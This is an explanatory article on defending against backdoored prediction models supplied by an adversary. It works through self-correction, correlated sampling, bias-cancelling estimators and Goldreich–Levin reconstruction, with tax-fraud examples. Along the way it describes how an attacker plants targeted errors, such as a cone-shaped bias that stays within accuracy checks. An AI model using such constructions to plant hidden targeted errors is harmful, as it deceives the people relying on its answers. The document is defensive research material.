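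Voting does not always take much computing power. Levine and Feizi's 3,000 digit classifiers take about 0.27 minutes each to train, or 13.5 hours in total on a single graphics processor. But the defender must be able to train models and must have data that are almost entirely unpoisoned. The IRS cannot train even one model, and if it also took its training data from Eve, she could poison every share.

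## How can answers to random questions correct a corrupted answer?

Smoothing fails against Eve because it only queries the model near the input. Queries spread across all possible filings would mostly get correct answers, but those answers normally reveal nothing about Ann's filing. They help only if a known equation relates the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for others.

Arithmetic has many such equations. Neekon Vafa's slides for his 2026 lecture use the example of a calculator with occasional bugs and a user who wants 595 + 1431. The user picks a random number r, computes 595 + r and 1431 − r, and adds the two results. The r cancels out, so the total should be 2026 whatever r was. The user repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common total, which may well be right even if the calculator fails on the original sum.

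A random self-reduction computes the answer to one fixed question from answers to questions that each look random. Self-correction uses this to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability.

### Programs with bugs

Both ideas are older than the worry about backdoors. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali first defined random self-reducibility in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Goldwasser is also the first author of the 2022 and 2024 papers on backdoors.

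*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993; first presented in 1990) applied the idea to software. Someone may have a fast program P that is meant to compute a function f, but not know whether to trust it. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that a formal proof of correctness is nearly always far more complex than the program and does not cover faulty hardware. Comparing P with a second program does not reveal a mistake that both programmers made.

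Blum and his co-authors proposed two procedures that access P only through queries. The self-tester estimates how often P is wrong on random inputs. If P passes, the self-corrector uses it to compute f(x) for any x. Not counting the queries, both procedures must run faster than computing f directly, which rules out a corrector that computes f without using P. A mitigator must meet the same requirement in the 2024 paper.

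### One subtraction

Suppose that f satisfies f(x + u) = f(x) + f(u) for all inputs. Addition here wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that f could be 7x modulo 101, the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. To find f(x), the corrector

1. draws u uniformly at random from all possible inputs;
2. queries P on x + u and on u;
3. subtracts, to get P(x + u) − P(u);
4. repeats this N times with fresh values of u and returns the most common result.

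Suppose x is 20, so the true value is 140 − 101 = 39, and Eve has changed the model's answer on 20 to 0. If u = 50, the queries are 70 and 50, the answers are 86 and 47, and their difference is 39, the true value. Eve's change can affect the result only if one of the queries is 20.

The number u is equally likely to be any input, and so is x + u, because adding a fixed x moves every input the same distance round the clock. If P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, each query gets a wrong answer with probability ε, and the trial fails with probability at most 2ε. This bound holds even though the two queries depend heavily on each other.

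With ε = 1%, a trial fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 trials fails less than once in 30 million. Warmbrand uses ε = 1/5, so a trial may fail up to 40% of the time. The vote still works, but it needs 677 trials for a standard bound to guarantee a failure rate below one in a million.

Once ε reaches 1/4, a trial may be wrong half the time and voting no longer helps. *Matrix Multiplication Reductions* (2024) notes that the standard methods for linear functions fail when average accuracy is low, and uses additive combinatorics instead. When the inputs are strings of bits and the answer is a single bit, no method of querying P can overcome the 1/4 limit. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so P can disagree with each of them on a quarter of inputs, and its answers then cannot show which function is correct.

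The self-tester can use the same equation, so it needs no correct labels. It draws random x₁ and x₂ and checks whether P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂). A program that always returns 0 would pass, so for remainders a further test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the output. For multiplication modulo a fixed number, Warmbrand reports that a program wrong on at most 1/864 of inputs very probably passes, and one wrong on at least 1/16 very probably fails. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 6,900 rounds of the main test. The IRS has no such equation for fraud, so it needs labelled filings to check Eve's model.

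### Random questions with a fixed part

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper introduces self-correction with the example of a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the corrector draws a random u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. It repeats this s times and takes the majority answer. The chance that this answer is wrong shrinks exponentially in s, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially in n.

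The example assumes that the 15% of inputs were chosen independently at random. That may describe bugs fairly well, but Eve chooses her errors. An input to P is a pair of numbers, and the query for x + u always contains x, so it is chosen at random only from the sums that start with x, which make up just 1/n of all sums.

If n is 10,000, Eve can make P's answer one too high whenever the first number is 595, which affects one addition in 10,000. Almost every trial for 595 + 1431 then gives 2027, so 2027 wins the vote almost unanimously. She could also target the final addition, because its two numbers always add up to 2026 when the earlier answers are right.

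Because its operands are themselves answers from P, that final addition has another weakness. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, call a reduction adaptive if later queries depend on earlier answers. Their definition requires each query to look random only as long as the earlier answers are correct, so choosing all the queries before seeing any answers is safer against Eve.

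The remedy is to hide both operands. For multiplication, Warmbrand's corrector splits x at random into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and uses

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

Each of the four pairs is equally likely to be any pair of numbers, so corrupting every product that involves 595 has almost no effect. If P is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time, and 166 repetitions bring the risk of a wrong result below one in a million. The user has to add reliably without P's help, which is easier than multiplying. Correcting an addition this way would itself require the user to add, which is presumably why the 2024 example leaves additions to P.

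### A random line through the input

Polynomials allow self-correction too, and they can describe far more complicated patterns than linear functions. Feigenbaum and Fortnow trace the method to Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, who used it to hide questions from the computers answering them. Richard Lipton then stated it in terms of polynomials and applied it to checking programs. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) developed it further, and Alam and Saalmann cite that paper for the version below.

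The numbers come from a finite field, for example the numbers 0 to 10 with arithmetic modulo 11. Because 11 is prime, division by anything except 0 works as usual. Let f be a polynomial in n variables whose terms multiply together at most d of them (counting repeats), and let x* be the input of interest. The corrector draws a random direction b, which is a list of n random numbers, and considers the line

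ℓ(t) = x* + t·b.

The line passes through x* at t = 0. The corrector queries the model at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1, which requires a field with at least d + 2 elements. Along the line, f is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so d + 1 correct values determine it. The corrector finds this polynomial and evaluates it at t = 0.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 3 modulo 11, so d = 2, and let x* = (2, 5). The true value is 13, which is 2 modulo 11. With the direction (1, 4), the three queries are:

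| t | Point | x₁x₂ + 3 | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 9) | 30 | 8 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | (5, 6) | 33 | 0 |

For any polynomial p of degree at most two, p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3). The corrected answer is therefore 3·8 − 3·0 + 0 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11, the true value. This calculation doesn't use the model's answer on (2, 5).

An error at one of the three points changes the result. If the model answered 5 instead of 0 on (4, 2), this line would give 24 − 15 = 9 instead of 2. The direction (3, 1) avoids that point. It leads to (5, 6), (8, 7) and (0, 8), where the values are 0, 4 and 3, and the formula gives −9, which is again 2 modulo 11.

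Each queried point is equally likely to be any of the 121 possible inputs, because b is random and stays random when multiplied by a non-zero t. If the model is wrong on at most 1/9 of inputs, which allows 13 errors, a line fails with probability at most 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. A majority vote over 11 lines fails at most 12% of the time, over 101 lines less than 0.3%, and over 235 lines, which take 705 queries, less than once in a million. If the model is wrong on only 1% of inputs, 33 queries are enough to bring the risk below one in three million.

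For a polynomial of degree d, the corresponding limit on the model's error is 1/(3(d + 1)), so a higher-degree polynomial requires a more accurate model. The saving arises because neither this limit nor the number of queries depends on the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in 20 variables can have 1,771 coefficients, and learning an arbitrary one from scratch takes at least that many labelled examples, while the corrector needs four queries per line.

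The method works because a polynomial's values are highly redundant. In the worked example, a polynomial with at most six coefficients determines all 121 answers. An error-correcting code similarly stores a message with enough redundancy that it can be recovered despite some damage. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* credits Madhu Sudan's 1992 thesis with an early explicit statement of this connection. In coding terms, Eve's model is a damaged codeword, and she can choose the location of the damage but not its amount.

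### What it costs to spoil one answer

These proofs don't depend on which inputs the model gets wrong. Blum and his co-authors were writing about faulty programs, but their argument also applies to a model from a malicious supplier. If a trial makes k queries, each equally likely to be any input, it fails with probability at most kε on every input x*, including one that Eve chose.

To make wrong results as common as right ones, even for Ann alone, Eve needs kε to be at least 1/2. With two queries, she has to corrupt at least a quarter of all inputs, and in the polynomial example, at least 21 of the 121. In the smoothing example, she only had to corrupt Ann's neighbourhood, which was less than a millionth of all filings. An accuracy test would expose a 25% error rate after a few dozen labelled cases.

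Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe a cryptographic use of random self-reductions that explains why a backdoor can't target particular questions. Someone with a weak private device wants to use a powerful shared computer to solve a problem x without revealing x to it. The device sends the computer queries, each of which, taken alone, has the same distribution for every x of a given length. No single query reveals whether the original question is about Ann, so a backdoor can't use one to treat her differently.

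Several queries together reveal x, since subtracting u from x + u gives x. Beaver and Feigenbaum therefore sent the queries to physically separated computers. The IRS can get the same protection by running its own copy of Eve's model, as long as the model computes each answer from the current query alone.

The random numbers must also be unknown to Eve when she builds the model. If the IRS always used the same published list of 11 values of u, she could corrupt the answers on x* + u for six of them and win every vote about x*.

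If the ground truth f is exactly linear or polynomial, it is also the canonical model. The corrected answer then equals f(x*) except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in the number of trials, no matter which sufficiently accurate model Eve sent. This meets the strict total variation standard for each answer separately. If the ground truth is only close to a polynomial, the inputs where they differ count toward the permitted error. For example, if the limit is 1/9 and the true labels differ from the polynomial on 5% of inputs, Eve's model can be wrong on up to about 6%.

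The accuracy test must also draw its inputs from the same distribution as the corrector's queries. If real filings are a small fraction of all possible filings, most uniformly random queries describe filings that nobody would submit. Eve's model could then pass a test on real filings and still be wrong on nearly every query. Wrap-around arithmetic keeps x + u within the range of valid inputs. With ordinary real numbers, x + u can fall outside that range, so correction needs another way to choose the points.

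## Does the method work when the model predicts real numbers?

Self-correction has so far relied on wrap-around arithmetic, which ordinary measurements lack. Suppose the IRS describes each filing by n real numbers and asks Eve's model how much tax the filer has underpaid, in thousands of dollars. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show that self-correction is still possible in this setting, but small errors in the model's answers can turn into much larger errors in the corrected answer.

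The method assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The defender has to know the region well enough to calculate where a line leaves it, and scales the region to fit in a ball of radius 1. The true labels must lie close to a linear function h, which multiplies each of the n input numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and may add a constant.

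### Why x* − u fails as a query

A natural first attempt is to reuse the earlier technique. The defender draws a random point u from the region, queries the model on u and on x* − u, and adds the answers. If h has no constant term, the two correct answers add up to h(x*).

The point u is uniform over the region, so Eve can rarely have corrupted the model's answer there. The other point, x* − u, is a problem because its distribution depends on x*. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with x* halfway between the centre and the surface. About 99% of the time, x* − u falls outside the ball, where the model's accuracy has never been tested. The other 1% of the time, it lands where the ball overlaps a copy of itself shifted by x*, and this overlap contains only about 1% of the ball's volume. By corrupting every input in the overlap, Eve controls every usable answer at x*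 − u and adds only about one percentage point to the model's error rate.

### Two uniform points on one line

The 2024 paper solves this with correlated sampling, which produces two points that lie on a line through x* but are each uniform over the region. The defender

1. draws a point x uniformly from the region;
2. follows the ray from x* through x until it leaves the region, and calls its length t;
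3. draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1, and places a second point x′ on the ray at distance t·V^(1/n) from x*.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that x′ has the same distribution as x, for every bounded convex region and every x* in it. As with the earlier queries, neither point on its own reveals anything about x*.

The exponent 1/n accounts for how volume grows with distance from x*. In a ball of radius 1 centred on x*, the volume within distance r of the centre is proportional to rⁿ, so a uniform point lies within that distance with probability rⁿ. The distance therefore has density nrⁿ⁻¹, which is far higher near the surface than near the centre. Choosing x′ evenly along the ray would instead put it within distance 1/2 of the centre half the time. With n = 100, that inner ball holds less than one part in 10³⁰ of the volume, so Eve could corrupt all of it without any measurable loss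 of accuracy and spoil half of the trials.

x′ should usually be nearer the far end of the line than x*, rather than spread evenly along it. It should be a uniform point, given that it lies on this line, but conditioning on an event of probability zero has no single meaning (the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox), so its distribution depends on which thin region the line stands for. Uniform points are spread evenly along the length of a very thin tube, but in a very thin cone with its tip at x*, most of them are near the wide end. The cone applies here because step 1 chooses a random direction from x*. Alam and Saalmann point out that the equally spaced points of the finite-field method have the wrong distribution over the real numbers, so that method does not carry over directly.

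### How small errors grow

In high dimensions, both points are almost always near the far end of the ray. With n = 100, x′ lies in the last tenth of the ray more than 99.99% of the time, and in the last 0.7% half the time. This holds wherever x* is, because the distance as a fraction of t always has the same distribution. The defender therefore has values at two points that are close together and far from x*, and must extend the line through them back to x*.

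If x is at distance r and x′ at distance r′, the extended line reaches x* at the value

g = (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′).

This equals h(x*) exactly if both answers agree with h. With r = 0.99 and r′ = 0.98, the formula becomes 99·f(x′) − 98·f(x). If each answer can be off by 0.001, the result can be off by 0.099 + 0.098 = 0.197, nearly 200 times as much. The two distances typically differ by about 1/n, so the error grows roughly in proportion to n.

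Some pairs lie much closer together than that, and their estimates are nearly useless. The mitigator discards every pair for which r/|r − r′| is greater than 4n and returns the median of the remaining estimates. Taking the most common estimate would not work, because even good estimates differ slightly. The median stays close to the good estimates, however wrong the others are, as long as more than half of the estimates are good.

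### The guarantee for linear functions

The theorem assumes that the true labels are within δ/20n of a linear function h on at least 99% of inputs, and that Eve's model is within δ/20n of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs. The mitigator's answer is then within δ of h(x*) for every x*, except with probability at most 4e^(−s), where s is the security parameter. This is the cutoff security defined earlier, with h as the canonical function.

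The factor of 20 keeps the error from a good pair below δ. At a good point, the model is within δ/20n of the label and the label is within δ/20n of h, so the model is within δ/10n of h. In the pairs that the mitigator keeps, the sizes of the two multipliers add up to at most 9n, so a good pair gives an error of at most 0.9δ. In the proof, at most 32% of the kept pairs contain a bad point, which leaves a large enough majority of good pairs for the median to be accurate.

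The mitigator draws 320·s pairs, so it makes at most 640·s queries per answer, or 12,800 for s = 20, regardless of how many features a filing has. It uses no labelled samples, whereas learning from scratch would take at least on the order of n. The prior accuracy check does need labels, from several hundred to roughly ten thousand depending on how far the model's true error rate is below 1%, but that number does not grow with n. The method therefore saves a substantial number of labels only when inputs have many thousands of features.

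The theorem also requires the most precision for those inputs. If the IRS wants answers within $100 and a filing has 100 features, Eve's model has to be accurate to five cents on 99% of filings. With 10,000 features, it has to be accurate to a twentieth of a cent. The tax people actually underpay would also have to follow a linear formula to the same precision on 99% of filings. This is hard to believe of human behaviour, though it is plausible for quantities computed by a formula.

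### What Eve can still do inside the error bar

The median protects against large errors at a few points, but not against tiny errors at nearly all points that push the estimate in the same direction. Suppose n = 100, the region is a ball, the true label is 0 everywhere, and Eve's target x* is the centre. She supplies the model

f(x) = 0.02·(1 − |x|),

where |x| is the distance from the centre. On more than 99% of the ball, this is within 0.001 of the truth. Along every ray from the centre, however, it is a perfectly straight line that rises to 0.02 at x*. Every pair of points gives an estimate of exactly 0.02, so the median is 0.02 too. Eve has turned an error of at most $1 on ordinary filings into an error of $20 on her target, and extra trials do not reduce it.

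The proven bound is looser than this. For a model accurate to 0.001 with n = 100, the theorem guarantees only that the answer is within 2 of the canonical one. The effect of Eve's cone stays far below that limit, though a better-designed cone could roughly double it. Eve also has to choose her target before she delivers the model, because the errors must line up with the distance from that point.

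### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Goldwasser and colleagues' improved mitigator uses clean labelled samples to counter this kind of push. It needs a stronger assumption about the ground truth, called benign noise. Each true label must equal h(x) plus a random error that doesn't depend on x, is symmetric about zero and is typically smaller than δ/n. Eve's model can still be malicious in any way that passes the accuracy check, which here allows errors larger than δ/n on up to 10% of inputs.

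For each labelled sample (x, y), the mitigator draws x′ as before and makes an estimate g of h(x*). This time it uses the true label y at x and the model's answer only at x′. Eve's contribution to g is the model's error at x′ multiplied by r/(r − r′). The defender cannot calculate this because the label at x′ is unknown. But the label at x is known, so the defender can calculate the same quantity with the two points swapped:

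b = (f(x) − y) · r′/(r′ − r).

Swapping x and x′ does not change their joint distribution, so b has the same distribution as Eve's contribution to g. The mitigator corrects each g by subtracting the b of a different pair. Eve's remaining influence is the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution, which is always symmetric about zero. The corrected estimates are therefore distributed symmetrically around h(x*).

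It matters that b comes from a different pair. Suppose two dependent quantities X and Y are equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). Each takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, but X − Y is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Its average is zero but its median is −1, so a method based on medians would give a biased answer.

### Why the mitigator averages medians

The mitigator still has to combine the corrected estimates into one answer. Up to a third of them may be wildly wrong, since Eve can make the model's errors arbitrarily large on a small share of inputs. Even one such estimate could ruin an average of them all. A standard remedy is median-of-means, which divides the estimates into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages.

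This fails when bad values are common enough to appear in most batches. In the 2024 paper's counterexample, a third of the values are −1, a third are 1, and the remaining third are a huge number c. The honest values are centred on 0. A batch of ten has a 98% chance of containing at least one c, and a single c shifts the batch average by c/10. Nearly all the averages are therefore far too high, and so is their median. Even with batches of two, 56% contain a bad value.

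The mitigator instead uses mean-of-medians, which divides m estimates into about √m batches of √m each, takes the median of each batch and then averages the medians. If most of the values in a batch are good, the batch's median stays within the range of the good values, however large the bad ones are. The average of the medians varies less as the number of batches grows.

The reversal alone would not give the right centre in the counterexample, because all the bad values there lie on one side and most batch medians would be 1. Mean-of-medians is unbiased only if the whole distribution, including the bad values, is symmetric, and subtracting b makes it symmetric. More advanced estimators converge faster, but Goldwasser and colleagues prefer this one partly because simplicity is an advantage in a security mechanism.

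### What the improved version achieves

The improved mitigator's answer averages exactly h(x*) for every x*, so Eve can no longer push Ann's result systematically up or down, though she can still make it more variable. The earlier filing has a canonical answer of 4.95, just below the audit threshold of 5. If the error bar reaches 5, Eve may be able to make the basic mitigator send that filing to an auditor nearly every time. With answers symmetric about 4.95, the improved mitigator sends it to an auditor at most half the time, which is an improvement, although the filer would otherwise never have been audited.

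The theorem also gives a tighter error bound. From a model accurate to δ/n, where n is the number of features, the method produces answers accurate to δ/n^(1/10). It uses about √n·ln n labelled samples, which for large n is far fewer than learning from scratch requires. This holds only when n is above roughly 10⁵¹, according to the theorem's formula. Even without this restriction the benefit would be modest, since at n = 100 the error would grow by a factor of 63 instead of 100.

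For a realistic n, the defender can choose the number of samples separately. The paper's bound requires about 48 million labelled samples to keep the answer within δ with 99% probability. A defender with that many labels could fit a linear function of 100 features directly, without Eve. The constants in the proof look loose, so the method may do much better in practice, but the current guarantee is useful mainly for its lack of bias.

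### Polynomials

The basic method extends to cases where the ground truth is close to a polynomial of degree d. The defender draws d + 1 points on one ray from x*, each uniformly distributed over the region, and queries the model on them. As in the finite-field version, d + 1 correct values determine the polynomial along that ray. The defender calculates the polynomial's value at x*, does this for s rays, and takes the median of the results.

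The advantage over learning from scratch is much larger for polynomials than for linear functions. A polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables can have about 4.6 million coefficients, and learning an arbitrary one takes at least that many labelled examples. The mitigator makes five queries per line and uses labels only for the accuracy check. The proof's bound implies that about 2,800 lines, or 14,000 queries, bring the risk of failure on a given input below one in a million. The method allows the model to exceed its error tolerance on up to 1/(20d) of inputs, where d is the degree, which is 1.25% for degree 4.

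The price is again precision. With n = 100 and d = 2, suppose the three points are at distances 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The value at the centre is then

4753·f(x₁) − 9603·f(x₂) + 4851·f(x₃).

If the model is accurate to 0.001, the result can be off by about 19, compared with 0.197 for the straight line. Each multiplier is a product of d fractions whose denominators are gaps between distances. With more points, two of them are more likely to lie very close together, and the proof allows for gaps as small as 1/(40nd²). Multiplying d such fractions makes the error grow on the order of (nd²)^d.

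To guarantee answers within δ, the theorem requires both the model and the true polynomial to be within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) of the labels on most inputs. For n = 100 and d = 2, the divisor is about four billion. For d = 4 it is about 10²¹, and standard double-precision numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits, cannot store ordinary answers that precisely. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming exact arithmetic on real numbers.

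### Why some of this growth is unavoidable

A better calculation could not remove the problem entirely. For example, on the ball of radius 1 in n = 100 dimensions, the degree-4 polynomial (1 − |x|²)² is within 0.01 of the constant polynomial 0 wherever |x|² is above 0.9, which covers 99.5% of the ball, but the two differ by 1 at the centre.

Suppose Eve's model answers 0 everywhere. Whichever polynomial is the truth, the model is accurate to 0.01 on over 99% of inputs. A mitigator that can only query the model gets the same zeros in both cases, so its answer at the centre must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. That is at least fifty times the original 0.01 error bound, however many queries the mitigator makes.

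For any even degree d, the polynomials 0 and (1 − |x|²)^(d/2) differ by less than n^(−d/4) on nearly all of the n-dimensional unit ball when n is large, but they differ by 1 at its centre. The error must therefore grow by a factor of at least order n^(d/4). Goldwasser and colleagues say that a slightly longer argument extends this result to a mitigator that also has random labelled samples.

Eve can attack with the same pair of polynomials. If the true function is 0 and she supplies the model (1 − |x|²)², every line through the centre gives an estimate of exactly 1, so the median is also 1. Her model is a polynomial of the right degree, so it contains no inconsistency that a mitigator could exploit.

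For n = 100 and d = 4, the theorem allows a growth of about 10²¹, but the counterexample shows only that a growth of 50 is necessary. The counterexample also concerns exact recovery, where the answer must be close to the true polynomial. Secure mitigation only requires the answer to be close to a canonical function that is accurate on most inputs, and in this example the constant 0 could be that function in both cases. A secure mitigator with much smaller growth may therefore exist, but nobody has constructed one.

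### Unbounded inputs and tick boxes

*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) gives an earlier method for correcting polynomials over all of n-dimensional space. It draws its query points from a Gaussian distribution because no uniform distribution exists there. It uses this correction to test whether a function is a low-degree polynomial or far from every such polynomial. The test works for any distribution of inputs, even an unknown one, whereas the mitigators need a known, uniform one, but its error grows exponentially faster than theirs. When the test tolerates small errors, it is also guaranteed to accept only functions that are close to a polynomial at every point, a condition that already excludes backdoors, as Goldwasser and colleagues remark.

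*On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) reduces the number of queries such tests need. About 1/ε queries, up to a constant factor, are enough to detect a function that differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs. Such a test might help check the IRS assumption about the ground truth. If Eve's model is close to both a linear function and the true labels on most inputs, the labels must be close to that linear function too. The test would have to tolerate small errors, and the model would have to accept inputs from anywhere in the space.

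Correlated sampling does not work when inputs consist of yes-or-no values, such as the tick boxes on a tax form. Written as zeros and ones, these inputs are the corners of a cube, and a straight line through two corners never passes through a third. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives a different method for linear functions on such inputs. When the model's answers are real numbers and the error rate is below the order of 1/log n, the method takes on the order of log n/log log n queries. This matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor, so the number of queries must grow with n, though very slowly. *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024) extends correction to polynomials of any fixed degree, with the number of queries bounded by a power of log n. Both methods require the model's answers to agree exactly with a polynomial on most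 inputs, so they do not handle the small errors that a model predicting real numbers makes almost everywhere.

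## Can an entire clean model be rebuilt from a suspect one?

The methods for linear functions and polynomials are local, meaning they correct one answer at a time. For some yes-or-no tasks, Goldwasser and colleagues give a global mitigator, which returns a complete replacement for Eve's model. It also works on tick boxes, which correlated sampling could not handle.

### Writing a yes-or-no rule as a sum

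Suppose a tax form consists of n tick boxes. A filing x is a list of n numbers, +1 for each ticked box and −1 for each empty one. The label is +1 for fraud and −1 for an honest filing. The method assumes all 2ⁿ possible filings are equally likely.

For any set S of boxes, the character χ_S multiplies together the entries in those boxes:

χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all boxes i in S.

The result is +1 if the number of empty boxes in S is even and −1 if it is odd. For the empty set it is always 1. The coefficient of S in a function f measures how closely f follows that character:

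f̂(S) = E[f(x)·χ_S(x)], averaged over all possible filings.

For a yes-or-no function f, the coefficient of χ_S is the share of filings on which f and χ_S agree minus the share on which they disagree. Every function of n tick boxes equals the sum of all 2ⁿ characters, each multiplied by its coefficient, and no other weights give the same function. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) is a textbook on the theory. The main fact needed here is Parseval's identity, by which the squared coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1 for a yes-or-no function.

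Take the rule that a filing is fraudulent if at least two of boxes 1, 2 and 3 are ticked. As a sum of characters, it is

maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If boxes 1 and 2 are ticked and box 3 is empty, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which means fraud. The squares of the four coefficients add up to 1, so every other coefficient is zero, however many more boxes the form has.

A function is Fourier τ-heavy if each of its Fourier coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority rule, for example, is ½-heavy. The squares of a yes-or-no function's coefficients cannot add up to more than 1, so a τ-heavy one has at most 1/τ² nonzero coefficients, and a short list of them describes the whole function.

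### The mitigator

The mitigator assumes that the true labels are close to some τ-heavy function h. It then

1. runs the Goldreich–Levin procedure, which queries Eve's model f and lists every set whose coefficient in f has size at least 2τ/3, and no set whose coefficient is smaller than τ/2;
2. discards the model's own values for the listed coefficients;
3. estimates each of them from clean labelled samples (x, y), as the average of y·χ_S(x);
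4. returns the function g that adds up the listed characters with these estimates as weights, or the sign of g if the task needs a yes-or-no answer.

Steps 2 and 3 differ from the usual way of learning a function with this procedure. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes the usual way, in which the learner lists the large coefficients and then estimates them by querying the same function again. Doing this with Eve's model would copy every small adjustment she had made to the coefficients.

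The IRS uses Eve's model only to find the few sets of boxes worth measuring. In principle it could find the list from clean samples alone, but it would have to test every set that might matter, and there can be far too many for that.

### How the search avoids checking every set

The Goldreich–Levin procedure divides all 2ⁿ sets into those that contain box 1 and those that don't. It estimates the weight of each group, meaning the sum of its squared coefficients, and drops any group whose weight is too small for it to contain a large coefficient. It repeats this on the remaining groups with box 2, then box 3, and so on, until each group left contains a single set.

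*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) identifies two facts that make this work. The squared coefficients add up to a constant, so only a few groups can have a large weight at any stage. And a modest number of queries is enough to estimate a group's weight, however many sets the group contains. Each group corresponds to one choice S among the boxes already considered. To estimate its weight, the defender queries random pairs of filings that agree on all the boxes not yet considered, multiplies the two answers by each other and by the values of χ_S on the two filings, and averages the products.

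For the majority rule on a form with 20 boxes, at most four groups survive each round. The search examines 150 groups in total, compared with 1,048,576 sets.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published the result in 1989 for a different purpose. According to the notes *The Goldreich-Levin Theorem*, it shows that anyone who could efficiently predict a certain bit about a one-way function's hidden input could also find an input that produces the same output, which is supposed to be infeasible. The result also belongs to the theory of error-correcting codes. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) describes it as the first list-decoding algorithm, meaning one that returns a short list of the messages a damaged codeword may have come from.

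The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of boxes. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes a version that finds all coefficients of size at least θ, with failure probability δ, using on the order of (n/θ²)·log(n/δθ) queries.

Using too few queries is risky. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied the procedure to a neural network that had learned to encode messages, with 10 to 800 queries. When there were too few, the procedure returned a wrong list for one part of the network. A wrong list would also be a security problem for the IRS, because the mistake could depend on what Eve had put in her model.

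### Why every accurate model gives the same list

The main theorem covers models that return numbers between −1 and 1. Their error is the average squared difference from the true labels, and the theorem requires it to be at most (τ/6)² for both Eve's model f and the heavy function h. The proof has four steps.

1. The square root of the average squared difference behaves like an ordinary distance. By this measure, f and h are each within τ/6 of the labels, so they are within τ/3 of each other.
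2. By Parseval's identity, the squared distance between f and h is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. No single coefficient can therefore differ by more than τ/3.
3. If a coefficient is at least τ in size in h, it is at least 2τ/3 in size in f, so the procedure lists it. If it is zero in h, it is at most τ/3 in size in f. That is below τ/2, so the procedure leaves it out.
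4. The list therefore contains exactly the sets with nonzero coefficients in h, except with negligible probability.

The function h depends only on the population. Eve's model affects the result only through the list, which is the same for every sufficiently accurate model, and the rest of the calculation uses clean samples. The distribution of g is therefore almost exactly the same whichever sufficiently accurate model Eve supplied, which meets the total variation standard for the whole model at once. The canonical distribution is the distribution of the model the mitigator would return if it queried h instead of f.

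Knowing in advance which clean filings the IRS will use wouldn't help Eve, as long as she can't change the filings or their labels and doesn't know the random numbers used in the search.

The new model is also accurate. It uses the same characters as h, and it weights them to fit the true labels. Its squared error can exceed that of h only because of sampling error, which the IRS can reduce by using more samples.

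When yes-or-no labels are written as +1 and −1, each wrong answer has a squared error of 4, so an error rate of ε₀ becomes a mean squared error of 4ε₀ in the theorem. This lowers the permitted error rate to (τ/12)². It is also why the new model's guaranteed error rate must be more than four times the old model's permitted rate.

### Three boxes out of twenty

For the majority rule, τ is ½, so the theorem permits an error rate of (1/24)² = 1/576. With 20 boxes, Eve's model can be wrong on about 1,820 of the 1,048,576 possible filings. She can choose which ones, for example fraudulent filings that the model will approve.

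Each wrong answer flips the sign of one ±1 term in the average that defines a coefficient. All 1,820 wrong answers together move any coefficient by at most 2/576, or about 0.0035, so the four true coefficients stay above 0.496 in size and the other 1,048,572 stay below 0.004. The listing thresholds are 1/4 and 1/3, so Eve's changes are far too small to move any coefficient across them.

The IRS then estimates the four coefficients from clean filings. With 510 filings, all four estimates are within 0.25 of the true values, with a risk of failure below one in a million. The four errors then add up to less than 1, which is too little to change the sign of the correct sum, since that sum is always +1 or −1. The new model therefore follows the majority rule on every possible filing, including all 1,820 that Eve corrupted. It consists of four sets of boxes and four weights, and the IRS no longer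 needs Eve's model.

The IRS could query every possible filing if there were 20 boxes, but 200 boxes allow about 10⁶⁰ filings. Even then, roughly ten million queries would find the right four sets with a risk of failure below one in a million.

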